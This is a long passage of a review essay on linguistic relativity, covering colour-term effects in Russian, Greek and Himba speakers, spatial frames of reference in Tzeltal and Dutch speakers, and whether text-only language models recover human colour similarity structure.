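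The two boundaries differed more clearly in the naming results. When Martinovic and colleagues showed dark blues more often than light ones, or the reverse, Russian speakers moved the line between *sinij* (dark blue) and *goluboj* (light blue). The same manipulation did not move the line between *goluboj* and *zelënyj* (green). Russian speakers in Aberdeen still switched from one blue to the other more sharply than the controls did, so their two words seem to mark a firmer distinction than "dark blue" and "light blue" do in English.

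The retest makes the 2007 advantage much less convincing, but the dark-pair explanation doesn't account for one result. Russian speakers responded even more slowly while rehearsing digits, which should have made the dark-pair problem worse, but the advantage disappeared. Unlike the Boston participants, nearly all the Aberdeen participants had grown up speaking Estonian, Lithuanian or Latvian as well as Russian. They also saw only near comparisons, whereas the Boston participants saw a mix of near and far ones, which may have drawn more attention to the colour names.

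### Left and right

If silent naming speeds up colour comparison, the effect might be stronger in the right half of the visual field, because the brain's left hemisphere receives signals from that half first and handles most language processing. Aubrey Gilbert, Terry Regier, Kay and Richard Ivry tested this in 2006 by showing participants a ring of coloured squares, all identical except one, and asking whether the odd one was on the left or the right.

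People found the odd square faster when it was green and the others were blue, or vice versa, but mainly when it was on the right. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, this advantage disappeared when participants did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial one. Drivonikou, Kay and colleagues, a team that included all four of the original researchers, soon reported supporting results in *Further evidence that Whorfian effects are stronger in the right visual field* (2007).

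The difference between left and right has not replicated reliably. Martinovic and colleagues list four papers from 2011 to 2014 that failed to reproduce it, one of them co-authored by Kay. Wakui and colleagues found no right-side advantage in a similar search task. They did not control eye movements, which could obscure such a difference, but other researchers flashed the colours too briefly for the eyes to move and also found none. These failures also weaken the case for the Russian blues effect, because Winawer and colleagues had presented the visual-field studies as converging evidence.

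### A brain signal in Greek speakers

Response times can't show at what stage language has its effect. Someone whose language has separate words for two blues may see them exactly as an English speaker does and use the words only when deciding which key to press. For *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception* (2009), Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues therefore recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Greek, like Russian, has separate basic terms for light blue (*ghalazio*) and dark blue (*ble*).

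Participants watched a stream of coloured shapes and pressed a button whenever a square appeared among the circles. Colour was irrelevant to the task. In some blocks most circles were dark blue and a few were light blue, or the reverse, and other blocks used light and dark green. The researchers subtracted the brain's response to the common shade from its response to the rare one. The difference usually dips between about 150 and 240 milliseconds after a rare shade appears. Researchers call this dip the visual mismatch negativity and have treated it as a sign that the brain detected a change automatically. The dip was about the same size for blue and green in English speakers, but larger for blue than for green in Greek speakers.

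This was perhaps the best evidence that language affects an early stage of vision, because the response came quickly and participants had no reason to name the colours. But in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026) point out that the original estimate was very imprecise. The effect accounted for 11% of the relevant variation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 27%.

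They repeated the experiment with 27 Russian speakers, using the same colours. The response to blue changes was no larger than to green ones. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.301, so the results were about 3.3 times as likely if responses to blue and green did not differ. This is only moderate evidence, partly because the dip was small for both colours.

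When the researchers separated the light circles from the dark ones, a dip appeared for rare light shades of both blue and green but not for rare dark ones. They attribute the dip to contrast adaptation. Cells in the visual system respond less to a contrast as it repeats, so during a run of dark circles, the cells that respond to light ones don't adapt. A light circle then produces a strong response regardless of which colour word people use for it.

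A second experiment tested 36 English speakers, who have separate basic terms for light and dark versions of some warm colours (pink and red, yellow and brown) but not for blue or green. If the signal depended on colour categories, it should have been larger for the warm colours, but it was not. This test was weaker than planned because as many participants called the "brown" circle green as called it brown.

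The third experiment gives the strongest evidence. Twenty-five people saw red and green circles, which clearly belong to different categories. When the two colours had equal lightness and saturation, a change from one to the other produced no reliable dip (a Bayes factor of 0.197). When they also differed in lightness, a dip appeared (a Bayes factor of 10.059). The dip is therefore a poor measure of whether the brain has noticed a new colour category.

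Contrast adaptation doesn't explain the original difference between Greek and English speakers, because both groups saw the same circles and the blue and green pairs had nearly identical differences in lightness. Martinovic and colleagues suggest that the finding came from an imprecise original estimate, in which case it would be largely due to chance. But they tested Russian speakers, so repeating the study with Greek speakers would be a more direct test.

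### A boundary that English lacks

Wakui and colleagues' experiment is the strongest recent evidence on the other side. They compared 43 Himba speakers from remote villages with people in Britain. Participants saw a ring of 12 coloured squares, 11 of them identical, and pressed a key to show whether the odd one was on the left or right. Naming the squares helps little because people don't know beforehand which colour to look for and usually answer within about a second.

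The Himba language used to have one word for green and blue. Its speakers have since adopted *grine* for green, with the boundary between green and blue in the same place as in English. They now find a green among blues faster than a green among slightly different greens, and their advantage is about as large as that of British participants. They showed no such advantage in a memory task about twenty years ago, before they adopted the word. The new word may explain the change, but the two studies used different tasks, which could also explain it.

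A second boundary, in the purples, allows a comparison between languages. Himba speakers divide these colours between *serandu*, which also includes red, and *burou*, which also includes blue. English speakers use several names for them, including blue, lilac, purple and pink. All the pairs in this part of the experiment therefore cross a boundary in English, but some fall within a single Himba category. Himba speakers took 803 milliseconds on average when the odd square was in a different Himba category from the others and 850 when it was in the same one. British participants took 550 and 566 milliseconds for the same two sets of pairs.

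The 16-millisecond difference among British participants suggests that some pairs were easier for everyone. The Himba difference was larger, at 47 milliseconds, but Himba speakers were also much slower overall, and slow responders tend to show larger differences of every kind. Martinovic and colleagues raised the same problem about the Russian blues. Slowness doesn't explain the whole gap, since the Himba difference is about 6% of their response time and the British one about 3%. When Wakui and colleagues compared nine people from each group who responded at similar speeds, the Himba difference was still larger, 36 milliseconds against 8, though with such small groups this is suggestive at best.

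### Which tasks produce an effect

*Perceiving colour through a language lens* (Kapelle and Flecken, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language and colour perception published since 2000. Only 14 compared speakers of different languages. Many of the others tested speakers of one language at a boundary such as that between green and blue, where a category effect might come from vision instead of words.

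They looked most closely at experiments that, like the Russian blues study, tried to block silent naming. Blocking language reduced the category effect fairly consistently when participants had to hold a colour in memory, but the results were mixed when the colours stayed in view. Side tasks that demanded an active response, such as reading words aloud, usually reduced the effect, while most passive ones did not.

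This supports the idea that people use colour words as memory aids, but harder side tasks take up more attention as well as more of the language system, and Kapelle and Flecken could not separate the two effects. They suggest that the eight-digit number in the Russian study may have had its effect partly by taking up attention. The Russian study used the grid to control for this, and people remembered it as accurately as the digits when they had no other task.

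Some findings are hard to fit into any simple account. Lithuanian has two basic terms for blue, and Norwegian has one. People who spoke both languages showed a category effect when the distracting words were in Lithuanian but not when they were in Norwegian. If distracting words in a language block its colour categories, the effect should have appeared with the Norwegian words and not the Lithuanian ones.

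The literature as a whole also warrants caution because samples are small on average, most papers don't report statistical power, and the review covered only published work, where positive results tend to be over-represented. Kapelle and Flecken recommend a large collaboration between laboratories to compare the tasks directly.

Learning an extra colour word doesn't appear to help people detect smaller differences between colours. Korean has a basic boundary within the greens that English lacks, and *Language and Color Perception* (2019) notes that Korean and English speakers have the same discrimination thresholds (the smallest colour differences they can detect), even though only Korean speakers showed categorical perception at that boundary. The Korean speakers' advantage appeared for colours that were already easy enough to tell apart.

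### Labels that feed back

The psychologist Gary Lupyan has proposed an explanation for why the effects come and go. On his label-feedback account, which Kapelle and Flecken describe in detail, seeing a greenish patch activates the word "green" because the two have so often occurred together. The word then activates the visual features that green things typically share, which strengthens those features in the person's impression of the patch and weakens the details that distinguish one green from another. For a moment, greens look more alike, and green and blue look more different.

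The account predicts that a stronger label will strengthen the effect and that blocking the label will weaken it. Winawer and colleagues' result with the digits fits the second prediction. As evidence for the first, Wakui and colleagues cite an experiment by Lewis Forder and Lupyan in which people looked for the odd one out among four colours. Participants were more accurate when the odd colour was across a category boundary from the others, but only after hearing a colour name such as "green".

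Label feedback can't fully explain category effects, because some people who can no longer name colours still show them. One patient, LEW, could hardly name or sort colours after losing much of his language. Yet he chose odd ones out by category and remembered a colour better when the alternatives came from a different category. Wakui and colleagues suggest that learning colour words helps the brain build categories that can later work without the words. That would explain LEW's results, but would make it harder to explain why rehearsing digits removes the effect in healthy Russian speakers.

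The account also depends so much on context that almost any pattern of successes and failures can seem to fit it. A more useful theory would predict how large the effect will be in a given situation.

### Memory as a weighted average

Cibelli and colleagues offer a theory of this kind, based on an older "category adjustment" model of memory. They assume that people everywhere represent colours in the same perceptual space. After seeing a colour, a person has a fine-grained but inexact memory of the shade and also remembers its category, which depends on the person's language. The best guess about the original colour combines the two.

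If both sources follow bell curves, the best guess is a weighted average:

estimate = [σ²c / (σ²c + σ²m)] × trace + [σ²m / (σ²c + σ²m)] × centre

- The trace is the remembered shade, as a position on a scale of hues.
- The centre is the best example of the category.
- σ²m is the variance of the memory, which is larger when the memory is vaguer.
- σ²c is the variance of the category, which is larger when the word covers a wider range of hues.

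Suppose the trace is at 100, the centre of the category is at 110 and the category's variance is 16. If the memory is sharp, with a variance of 4, the trace gets a weight of 16/20, or 0.8, and the centre gets 0.2. The estimate is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = 102. If the memory is vaguer, with a variance of 16, the two weights are equal and the estimate is 105. The shade and the word are the same in both cases, but the person with the vaguer memory remembers a colour three units closer to the centre of the category.

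The same calculation can produce categorical perception if a neighbouring category is added. With the new category's centre at 84 and the same variance, the boundary falls at 97. The table shows what happens to three shades that start out six units apart.

| Memory variance | Shade 94 | Shade 100 | Shade 106 | Gap across the boundary (94 to 100) | Gap within the category (100 to 106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
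| 0 | 94 | 100 | 106 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 92 | 102 | 106.8 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 89 | 105 | 108 | 16 | 3 |

As memory gets worse, the estimates for two shades move further apart if the shades have different names and closer together if they share a name. The full model allows for doubt about which category a shade belongs to, but with these numbers that changes the estimates by only about a tenth of a unit.

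It also explains why people in the memory experiments do better when the colour they have to remember is the more typical of the two, even though the pair is the same. Researchers have found this asymmetry in English, Berinmo and Himba speakers. Suppose a person with the vaguer memory sees shade 100 and later has to choose between 100 and 106. They remember 105, so they are likely to pick 106, which is wrong. If they see 106 first, they remember 108 and are likely to choose correctly.

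To test the role of uncertainty, Cibelli and colleagues asked 20 English speakers to recreate colours with a colour wheel. Sometimes the original stayed on the screen, and sometimes it disappeared after half a second and participants waited another second before responding. Errors were clearly larger after the delay, and a model that used the English categories green and blue fitted these errors better than one without categories. When the original stayed visible, the categories improved the fit only slightly.

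They then built a model for each language from its speakers' colour names and compared it with the earlier memory results. On the Berinmo speakers' results, the Berinmo model had an average squared error of 0.0017, compared with 0.0080 for the English model. The English model fit the English speakers' results better, and a comparison between Himba and English gave the same pattern. This is better evidence for an influence of language than the colour-wheel experiment, because a universal visual bias would not make each group's results fit the model of its own language best.

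However, the categories in the colour-wheel experiment may have been words that participants were consciously repeating. Afterwards, at least 13 of the 20 said they had used names or verbal descriptions such as "teal" and "olive green" to remember the colours. Pinker had described much the same process, in which a verbal memory backs up a visual one. The model gives a reason to rely on the verbal memory, but it explains an effect on memory and isn't evidence that words change what people see.

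### When information is poor

The weighted-average model predicts that language matters most when other information is poor. This would explain why stopping people from using words affects memory tasks most consistently, and why Russian speakers got no benefit from their colour words on easy comparisons, even in the original study. It could also explain some failed replications, since people who can see a colour clearly have little reason to rely on its name.

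Korean speakers had no advantage at the smallest detectable differences, even though two colours that a person can barely tell apart provide about as little information as possible. This seems to contradict the prediction, but a word can help only if it preserves something that the visual impression has lost. After a delay it can, because "green" is easier to remember than an exact shade. When the colours are still in view, the person has to choose the word from the same faint impression, so the word adds no information.

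The Himba search results are harder to explain this way, since the squares were in view and easy to tell apart. People who glimpse a colour from the corner of the eye may be uncertain enough about it for categories to help, but Wakui and colleagues did not vary how clearly people could see the squares. Cibelli and colleagues varied uncertainty, but only with English speakers. An experiment that compared speakers of different languages after different delays would test the theory more directly, because the difference between the groups should grow as their memories fade.

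## Do people whose languages use compass directions reason about space differently?

Colour may be an unfair test of linguistic relativity. Li and Gleitman (2002) point out in *Turning the tables* that learning of any kind is least likely to affect low-level perception, such as telling two hues apart. Saying where things are depends more on memory and reasoning, and languages differ widely in how they do it. English speakers ask for the spoon to the left of the teacup, while speakers of the Mayan language Tzeltal can ask for the spoon uphill of it, even when the table is level.

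### Three frames of reference

A spatial frame of reference is the system a speaker uses to say where things are. *Returning the tables* (Levinson, Kita and colleagues, 2002) sorts the frames found in more than 20 languages into three types. A relative frame uses the viewer's own left, right, front and back. An intrinsic frame uses the sides of an object, such as the front of a chair. An absolute frame uses fixed directions such as north or uphill.

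Suppose a woman sits facing north at a table. A toy truck and a cup are in front of her. The cup is just west of the truck, and the truck's front points at it. She can describe the scene in all three frames, but different movements make different descriptions false.

| Frame | Description | She walks to the far side of the table | Someone turns only the truck around | Someone turns the whole table around |
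|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | "The cup is to the left of the truck, as I see it" | False | True | False |
| Intrinsic | "The cup is at the truck's front" | True | False | True |
| Absolute | "The cup is west of the truck" | True | True | False |

English speakers mostly use the relative frame for objects on a table. When Li and Gleitman asked pairs of American students to describe photographs of a toy girl and an umbrella, 82% of the descriptions were relative, 18% intrinsic and none absolute.

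Tzeltal speakers in the community of Tenejapa use absolute and intrinsic frames. The land there slopes down from south to north, so "uphill" also means south, and people use it that way even on flat ground. Levinson and colleagues tell of a Tenejapan in an unfamiliar city at night who asked a companion whether the hot tap was the uphill or the downhill one. A single term covers both east and west, the directions across the slope, so the system isn't quite a compass. *Time and Space in Tzeltal* adds that speakers sometimes say "in front of" from their own viewpoint, but have no matching use of "left" and "right".

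Levinson and colleagues argue that a language like this affects what its speakers have to remember. Someone who remembers that the cup was left of the truck can't work out later that the cup was west of the truck unless they also remember which way they were facing. People who may have to report a scene in absolute terms therefore need to notice and remember absolute directions when they see it. This is a good argument that Tzeltal speakers keep track of uphill and downhill, but they could also remember left and right.

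### The rotation task

Psychologists test which frame people use in memory by turning them around. A participant faces west and sees three toy animals in a row, all pointing north, which is to the participant's right. The experimenter takes the animals away. After a short delay, the participant turns 180 degrees to face another table, and the experimenter returns the animals with an instruction such as "make it the same".

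Someone who remembered the row in relative terms will point the animals to the right again, which is now south. Someone who remembered it in absolute terms will point them north, which is now to the left. Someone who remembered it in intrinsic terms, such as "the cow is at the pig's tail", could give either answer. If the person remembered the animals as facing some other object, the answer depends on where that object is after the turn.

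Brown and Levinson (1993), in *Linguistic and non linguistic coding of spatial arrays*, reported the task's first use in Tenejapa, where the great majority of Tzeltal speakers kept the animals pointing in the same absolute direction. In 1998, Eric Pederson and colleagues published a comparison of five languages. Speakers of Tzeltal, Arrernte (Australia) and Longgu (Solomon Islands), which all use absolute frames, rebuilt the row in absolute terms, while Dutch and Japanese speakers rebuilt it in relative terms. A sample of 20 of the Dutch participants averaged 0.55 absolute answers in five trials.

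Other tasks gave similar results. In one, people watched a toy man walk along a path, turned around, and picked out the same path on a maze. Tzeltal and Arrernte speakers chose the path that matched in absolute terms, while Dutch and Japanese speakers chose the one that matched in relative terms. Levinson and colleagues also cite two films, made two years apart, of the same story being told in an Aboriginal Australian community. The gestures kept every direction the same in both tellings, including a boat's roll to the west. Gestures are useful evidence because, unlike the rotation task, they don't depend on how the speaker interprets an instruction.

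### Moving the landmarks

Li and Gleitman suspected that the surroundings had produced the difference. The Tzeltal speakers had done the task outdoors on a hillside near a large house, and the Dutch speakers in a laboratory. So the researchers tested only English speakers, who were students at the University of Pennsylvania, and varied the setting.

In a bare room with the blinds down, the students mostly gave relative answers. With the blinds up and the university library in view, or outdoors on the campus, some consistently gave relative answers and others consistently gave absolute ones. The difference between blinds up and blinds down fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056, with ten students in each condition). The difference between the blinds-down group and the 20 students tested outdoors was significant (p = 0.035).

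In another experiment, Li and Gleitman put a pair of toy ducks at one end of each table. When the ducks were on the student's right at both tables, students answered as Dutch speakers had. When the ducks were at the south end of both tables, which put them on opposite sides of the student before and after the turn, students answered as Tzeltal speakers had.

Li and Gleitman concluded that people use whatever cues are around them. The instruction "Make it the same" is ambiguous, and when the cues don't settle what it means, people guess what the experimenter wants from how their community usually talks. Language would then affect how people understand an instruction rather than how they think about space. The students' questions fit this account, since 70% of those who could see landmarks asked what the instruction meant, compared with 20% of those who could not.

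Levinson and colleagues replied that the setting could not explain their results, because they had tested the Arrernte speakers in a room with no windows. They also gave the task to 20 Dutch students outdoors, between a tower block and a library. The average was 0.60 absolute answers in five trials, almost the same as the 0.55 found indoors.

The Dutch students, however, did a harder version of the task than the Americans. They had to pick the right three animals out of four, whereas the Americans got back only the three they had seen. Levinson and colleagues think the easier version left the Americans free to wonder what the experimenters wanted. But they also report that the first Tzeltal speakers got the easier version. The original comparison of Tzeltal and Dutch speakers therefore mixed two versions of the task, although the Arrernte and Longgu speakers gave absolute answers on the harder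 one.

Levinson and colleagues have a stronger reply to the duck experiment. Students may have remembered the animals as facing the ducks, which is an intrinsic description and a common one in English. After a half-turn, this gives the same answer as remembering absolute directions. Levinson and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a quarter-turn, after which the two give different answers. Ten Dutch participants followed the ducks on an average of 3.7 trials out of five, so they were mostly not using absolute directions. In a separate test with a half-turn, participants followed the ducks on 3.8 trials when they got three animals back. When they had to choose from four, and so had more to remember, they followed the ducks on only 1.0 and went back to using left and right.

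The same problem affects the outdoor results, because a student who remembers the animals as facing the library is using a landmark rather than a direction. Li and Gleitman did show that small changes in procedure can greatly change the results. When ten students walked around to the far side of the same table instead of turning to a new one, nine gave the answer that counts as absolute.

### Tasks with one right answer

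The rotation task accepts either answer, so it measures what people do by default. *Spatial Reasoning Skills in Tenejapan Mayans* (Li, Abarbanell and Papafragou, 2005) tested what Tzeltal speakers can do by giving them tasks with a single right answer.

In one task, 26 adults memorised a card with two coloured dots, covered it, and carried it to another table. They then chose the matching card from four identical ones lying at different angles. Half turned the covered card with their bodies, so the dots stayed in the same position relative to them, and chose correctly 85% of the time. The other half kept the card's orientation in the room fixed and chose correctly 74% of the time. The difference could be chance, but both groups did far better than the 25% expected from guessing.

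Another 24 adults sat on a swivel chair between two boxes and saw which one would hold a coin. The experimenter blindfolded them, spun the chair slowly, took off the blindfold and asked them to find the coin. They chose the right box 92% of the time when the boxes were attached to the chair and turned with it, and 80% when the boxes stayed on the floor. Li and colleagues concluded that Tzeltal speakers can reason from their own left and right without using those words for space, and often find this easier than using fixed directions. A 2011 paper by the same researchers with Lila Gleitman reached the same conclusion.

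Bohnemeyer and Levinson, in *Framing Whorf*, objected that none of these tasks requires a relative frame. A participant can remember that the red dot was near one hand, or that the coin was on the side where they keep their money. These are intrinsic descriptions based on the person's own body, and Tzeltal has ordinary ways to express them. They also argued that the comparison was uneven, because people can feel where their hands are but have to work to keep track of a room while they turn.

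They offered an earlier experiment with mirror images as a better test. Dutch speakers reliably told a figure from its mirror image. Of 16 Tenejapans, only one could learn to do so, and 13 still accepted the mirror image after instruction and training. This is the best evidence that Tzeltal speakers find some left-right distinctions hard to make, rather than just pay less attention to them. But learning to read also trains people to tell "b" from "d", so schooling might explain some of the gap. Such a difficulty would also have practical consequences, because intelligence tests often depend on which side of one shape another shape is on, according to *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*.

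The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. According to Bohnemeyer and Levinson, Li and her colleagues repeated the original rotation task in Tenejapa and got the same result. So Tzeltal speakers default to absolute directions but can also solve problems by reference to their own bodies.

### When words work as tools

Ünal and Papafragou (2016) distinguish two ways language might affect thought. It could act as a lens that makes some categories more noticeable, or as a toolkit that gives people an extra way to represent things. Frames of reference seem to work mostly as a lens, whereas number words seem to work as a toolkit.

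Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2008 that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has no words for exact numbers, not even "one". Its speakers could still match one set of objects with another of the same size while both were in view, but they became inaccurate when they had to remember the quantity. In 2022, Benjamin Pitt and colleagues found a similar limit among the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of Bolivia, some of whom can count much further than others. People could reproduce quantities exactly only up to about the number they could count to.

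A Tzeltal speaker can remember which hand a coin was near without thinking "left." The body provides no similar way to tell 14 from 15, so someone without a list of number words or a substitute such as a tally loses track. People who count higher may also have had more practice with numbers in general, so it is hard to attribute their accuracy to the words alone.

### Children and apes

If people in the rotation task are only guessing what the experimenter wants, a clear instruction should change their answers. Haun, Rapold and colleagues (2011), in *Plasticity of human spatial cognition*, tested this with 12 children from a Dutch village and 12 Haiǁom children from northern Namibia. The Haiǁom are traditionally hunter-gatherers, and their language mainly uses north, south, east and west, though it also has words for left and right. All the children went to school, and their average age was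 about eight and a half.

Each child memorised an arrangement of toy animals on a table on one side of the school building, then walked around to a table on the other side and rebuilt the arrangement there. The child faced south at the first table and west at the second, so each frame of reference led to a different arrangement. If the animals first pointed west, away from the school and to the child's right, a child using left and right would point them north at the second table, a child using the compass would point them west, and a child using the school as a reference would point them east.

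All 12 Dutch children used left and right for a simple row of animals, while 10 of the 12 Haiǁom children used compass directions. The researchers then gave the children a harder arrangement of six toys. At first they didn't say which frame of reference to use, and then they told the children to use the other group's. The table shows how many children used each frame.

| Frame the child used | Dutch, free choice | Haiǁom, free choice | Dutch, told to use the compass | Haiǁom, told to use left and right |
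|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 12 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| School building | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Compass | 0 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| None clearly | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Only five of the 24 children switched, although all of them had passed a practice round with two toys. The median score fell from 91% to 18% in the Dutch group and from 82% to 18% in the Haiǁom group. These drops exaggerate the difficulty, because a child who ignored the instruction and rebuilt the toys perfectly in the usual way would also score badly. Still, it is hard to see why most of the children would fail if they had only been guessing what "the same" meant. Switching between any two methods takes effort, so the researchers later gave 16 more Haiǁom children both kinds of instruction, in varying order. They concluded that the groups differ in competence as well as preference.

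Haun and colleagues reported in 2006 that young children and other great apes tend to rely on their surroundings rather than on their own left and right. According to Carstensen, in *Précis of Universals and variation in language and thought*, this suggests that humans share a bias with other primates and that English-speaking adults depart from it. If so, the habits of Dutch and English speakers most need explaining.

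Other evidence points the other way. Li and Gleitman describe experiments in which nine-month-old babies learned that something interesting would appear on one side of them, and an experimenter then turned them around. In a laboratory or an unfamiliar office, the babies mostly reached towards the same side of their body, but at home they reached towards the correct place in the room. The frame of reference a child naturally uses seems to depend on familiarity with the surroundings as well as age.

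### Language, culture or terrain?

Terrain alone can't explain the differences between communities. Levinson and colleagues compare three related Mayan languages whose speakers live in similar terrain. Mopan speakers use only the intrinsic frame, Tzeltal speakers use the absolute and intrinsic frames, and Yukatek speakers use all three. Tzeltal speakers also keep their sense of "uphill" when they travel far from their hills.

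Schooling doesn't seem to be the main cause either. The Haiǁom and Dutch children all went to school, and Levinson and colleagues found no general link between literacy and choice of frame across their sample. But Haiǁom and Dutch families live very differently, and people who hunt and gather across open savannah have reasons to keep track of north whatever language they speak.

Pederson tried to separate language from way of life by comparing two groups of Tamil speakers in India, one that prefers relative terms and one that prefers absolute terms. According to Li and Gleitman, the groups did not differ reliably in the task with the row of animals. They differed as predicted in another task, but the group that preferred relative terms was also more urban.

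Carstensen took a more direct approach, testing English-speaking adults while something kept their language system busy. If English only overrides a bias that humans share with other primates, the adults should have shifted towards that bias. Carstensen found no sign of such a shift, whereas silently rehearsing digits had removed the Russian speakers' advantage with blues. Language may not cause the difference in spatial frames, or years of speaking may change spatial habits so thoroughly that blocking speech for a few minutes doesn't undo them.

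Assigning each community a single frame may also be a mistake. In another 2022 study, Pitt and colleagues found that the same Tsimane' adults relied on their surroundings for left-right arrangements and on their own bodies for front-back ones. This may be partly because people generally find left and right harder to tell apart than front and back. The standard rotation task lays the animals out from left to right, the arrangement for which people have most reason to rely on their surroundings.

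Strong evidence shows that communities differ in the frame they use by default, and that the default usually matches how they talk. Some evidence, mainly from the mirror images and the children who could not switch, suggests that they also differ in ability. The evidence that language causes these differences is weaker, because children learn to talk about space while learning to find their way around a particular place, among people who do both in the same way. A text-only model has no body and does not move through any terrain, so if it favours one frame, the preference must come from what people have written.

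## Do models trained only on text recover human colours and object categories?

People who are blind from birth learn most of what they know about colour from other people's words, so they are the closest human counterpart to a text-only model. The comparison is rough, because a blind person can also handle a ripe tomato, feel the sun's heat and ask questions, and a model is trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

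### What people born blind know

Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. They can also reason about colour. Barratt's *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021) describes a study in which Judy Kim and colleagues tested 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. The blind participants understood that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why, according to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*.

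Blind people's knowledge of appearance has gaps, though. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 blind adults with two sighted groups. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both blind and sighted people judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. The same paper describes an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. So a person can know a fact about colour without using it to judge which things are alike.

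Blind people's sense of colour similarity also differs from sighted people's. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, participants ranked all pairs of nine colour names by similarity. The rankings of people with no sight since birth all fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Colour-blind people's rankings formed the usual colour circle when they heard only the names, but the circle collapsed between red and green when they looked at the colours themselves. They had presumably learned from other people about a difference they could not see. In Saysani's (2019) *How the Blind Hear Colour*, blind people matched musical tones to colour names much as sighted people did, except that they did not separate red from green.

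Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge comes from language. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argue that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. People rarely mention what everyone can see, and a writer is more likely to remark on a white crow than a black one. Text-only models face the same problem.

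### How word counts can put colours in order

Text contains information about how colours relate because similar colours tend to occur in the same things. Flames range from orange to red, and berries from red through purple to blue, so writers use the words for similar colours near the same nouns. The table gives invented counts of how often four colour words appear near four nouns.

| | Flame | Sunset | Berry | Sea |
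|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Purple | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Each row is a crude embedding. A common way to compare two rows is cosine similarity, which is 0 when the words share no contexts and 1 when they occur with every noun in the same proportions. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For orange and red this gives (6 × 5 + 5 × 4) / (√61 × √57) = 0.85.

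Red and purple score 0.68, and purple and blue 0.56. The scores are lower for orange and purple and for red and blue, at 0.26 or 0.27, and lowest for orange and blue, at 0.09. The counts therefore put the words in the order orange, red, purple, blue, although nothing in the table describes how a colour looks. But red and green both occur near "apple", "traffic light" and "Christmas", so counts like these would make them seem more alike than they look.

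In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether real models pick up this order. They took the 18 colour words that English speakers used most often for the 330 survey chips and found each word's average position in CIELAB colour space. They compared the similarities between these positions with the similarities between the words' embeddings in three early text-only models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

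When the colour words appeared in sentences from the web, the best layer of BERT, a Google model from 2018, reached a correlation of 0.26. That is low, but shuffling the colours removed the correlation, so it was unlikely to be chance. A simple table of associations between words up to three words apart reached 0.17, and fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed embedding, reached 0.23. So fairly simple word statistics captured most of what BERT had learned about colour. The agreement came mainly from broad clusters. Violet was near purple, lavender and pink in both spaces, but the order within a cluster often differed. Colour words that often occur in set phrases matched less well, perhaps because phrases like "red tape" add noise.

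*Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) reports that Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick also recovered human-like colour representations from language models in 2022. These early results support only a coarse similarity structure shared by models and humans.

### Asking models to compare colours

In a later study, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models, much as they would ask people, to rate how similar two colours, sounds or tastes were. They gave each colour as a hex code, the six-character code web designers use for amounts of red, green and blue (#FF0000 is pure red). Each prompt included three example ratings from people. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 was also trained on images. The table gives the correlations the researchers highlight.

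| Sense | Items | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on consonants about as well as they agreed among themselves, so its result is better than it looks. Agreement between two halves of the raters was only 0.46. The colour result may overstate the models' ability, because the human ratings came from a classic published experiment that could have been described in their training data. The pitch and consonant ratings were new.

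Training on images did not give GPT-4 a special advantage on colour. It beat the average of the other two models by 0.15 on colour and by 0.16 on both pitch and taste, which images hardly help with. Marjieh and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 did better because of better training on text.

The models may reach human-like answers in a different way from people. Most people who hear two notes an octave apart as similar have never calculated a frequency ratio. When asked to explain its pitch ratings, however, GPT-4 referred to octaves and frequency ratios, which it could have learned from books on music theory.

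### Matching colours without labels

A high correlation can also hide large differences, so *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter test. Ordinary representational similarity analysis starts with the colours in the two tables already matched. The stricter method removes the labels and infers the pairing from the distances alone.

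Suppose a person rates navy and sky blue 3 apart, sky blue and leaf green 6 apart, and navy and leaf green 8 apart. A model rates three unlabelled colours, with A and B 6 apart, B and C 3 apart, and A and C 8 apart. Only one pairing makes the tables agree: A is leaf green, B is sky blue and C is navy. For larger tables, the computer looks for the pairing that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl.

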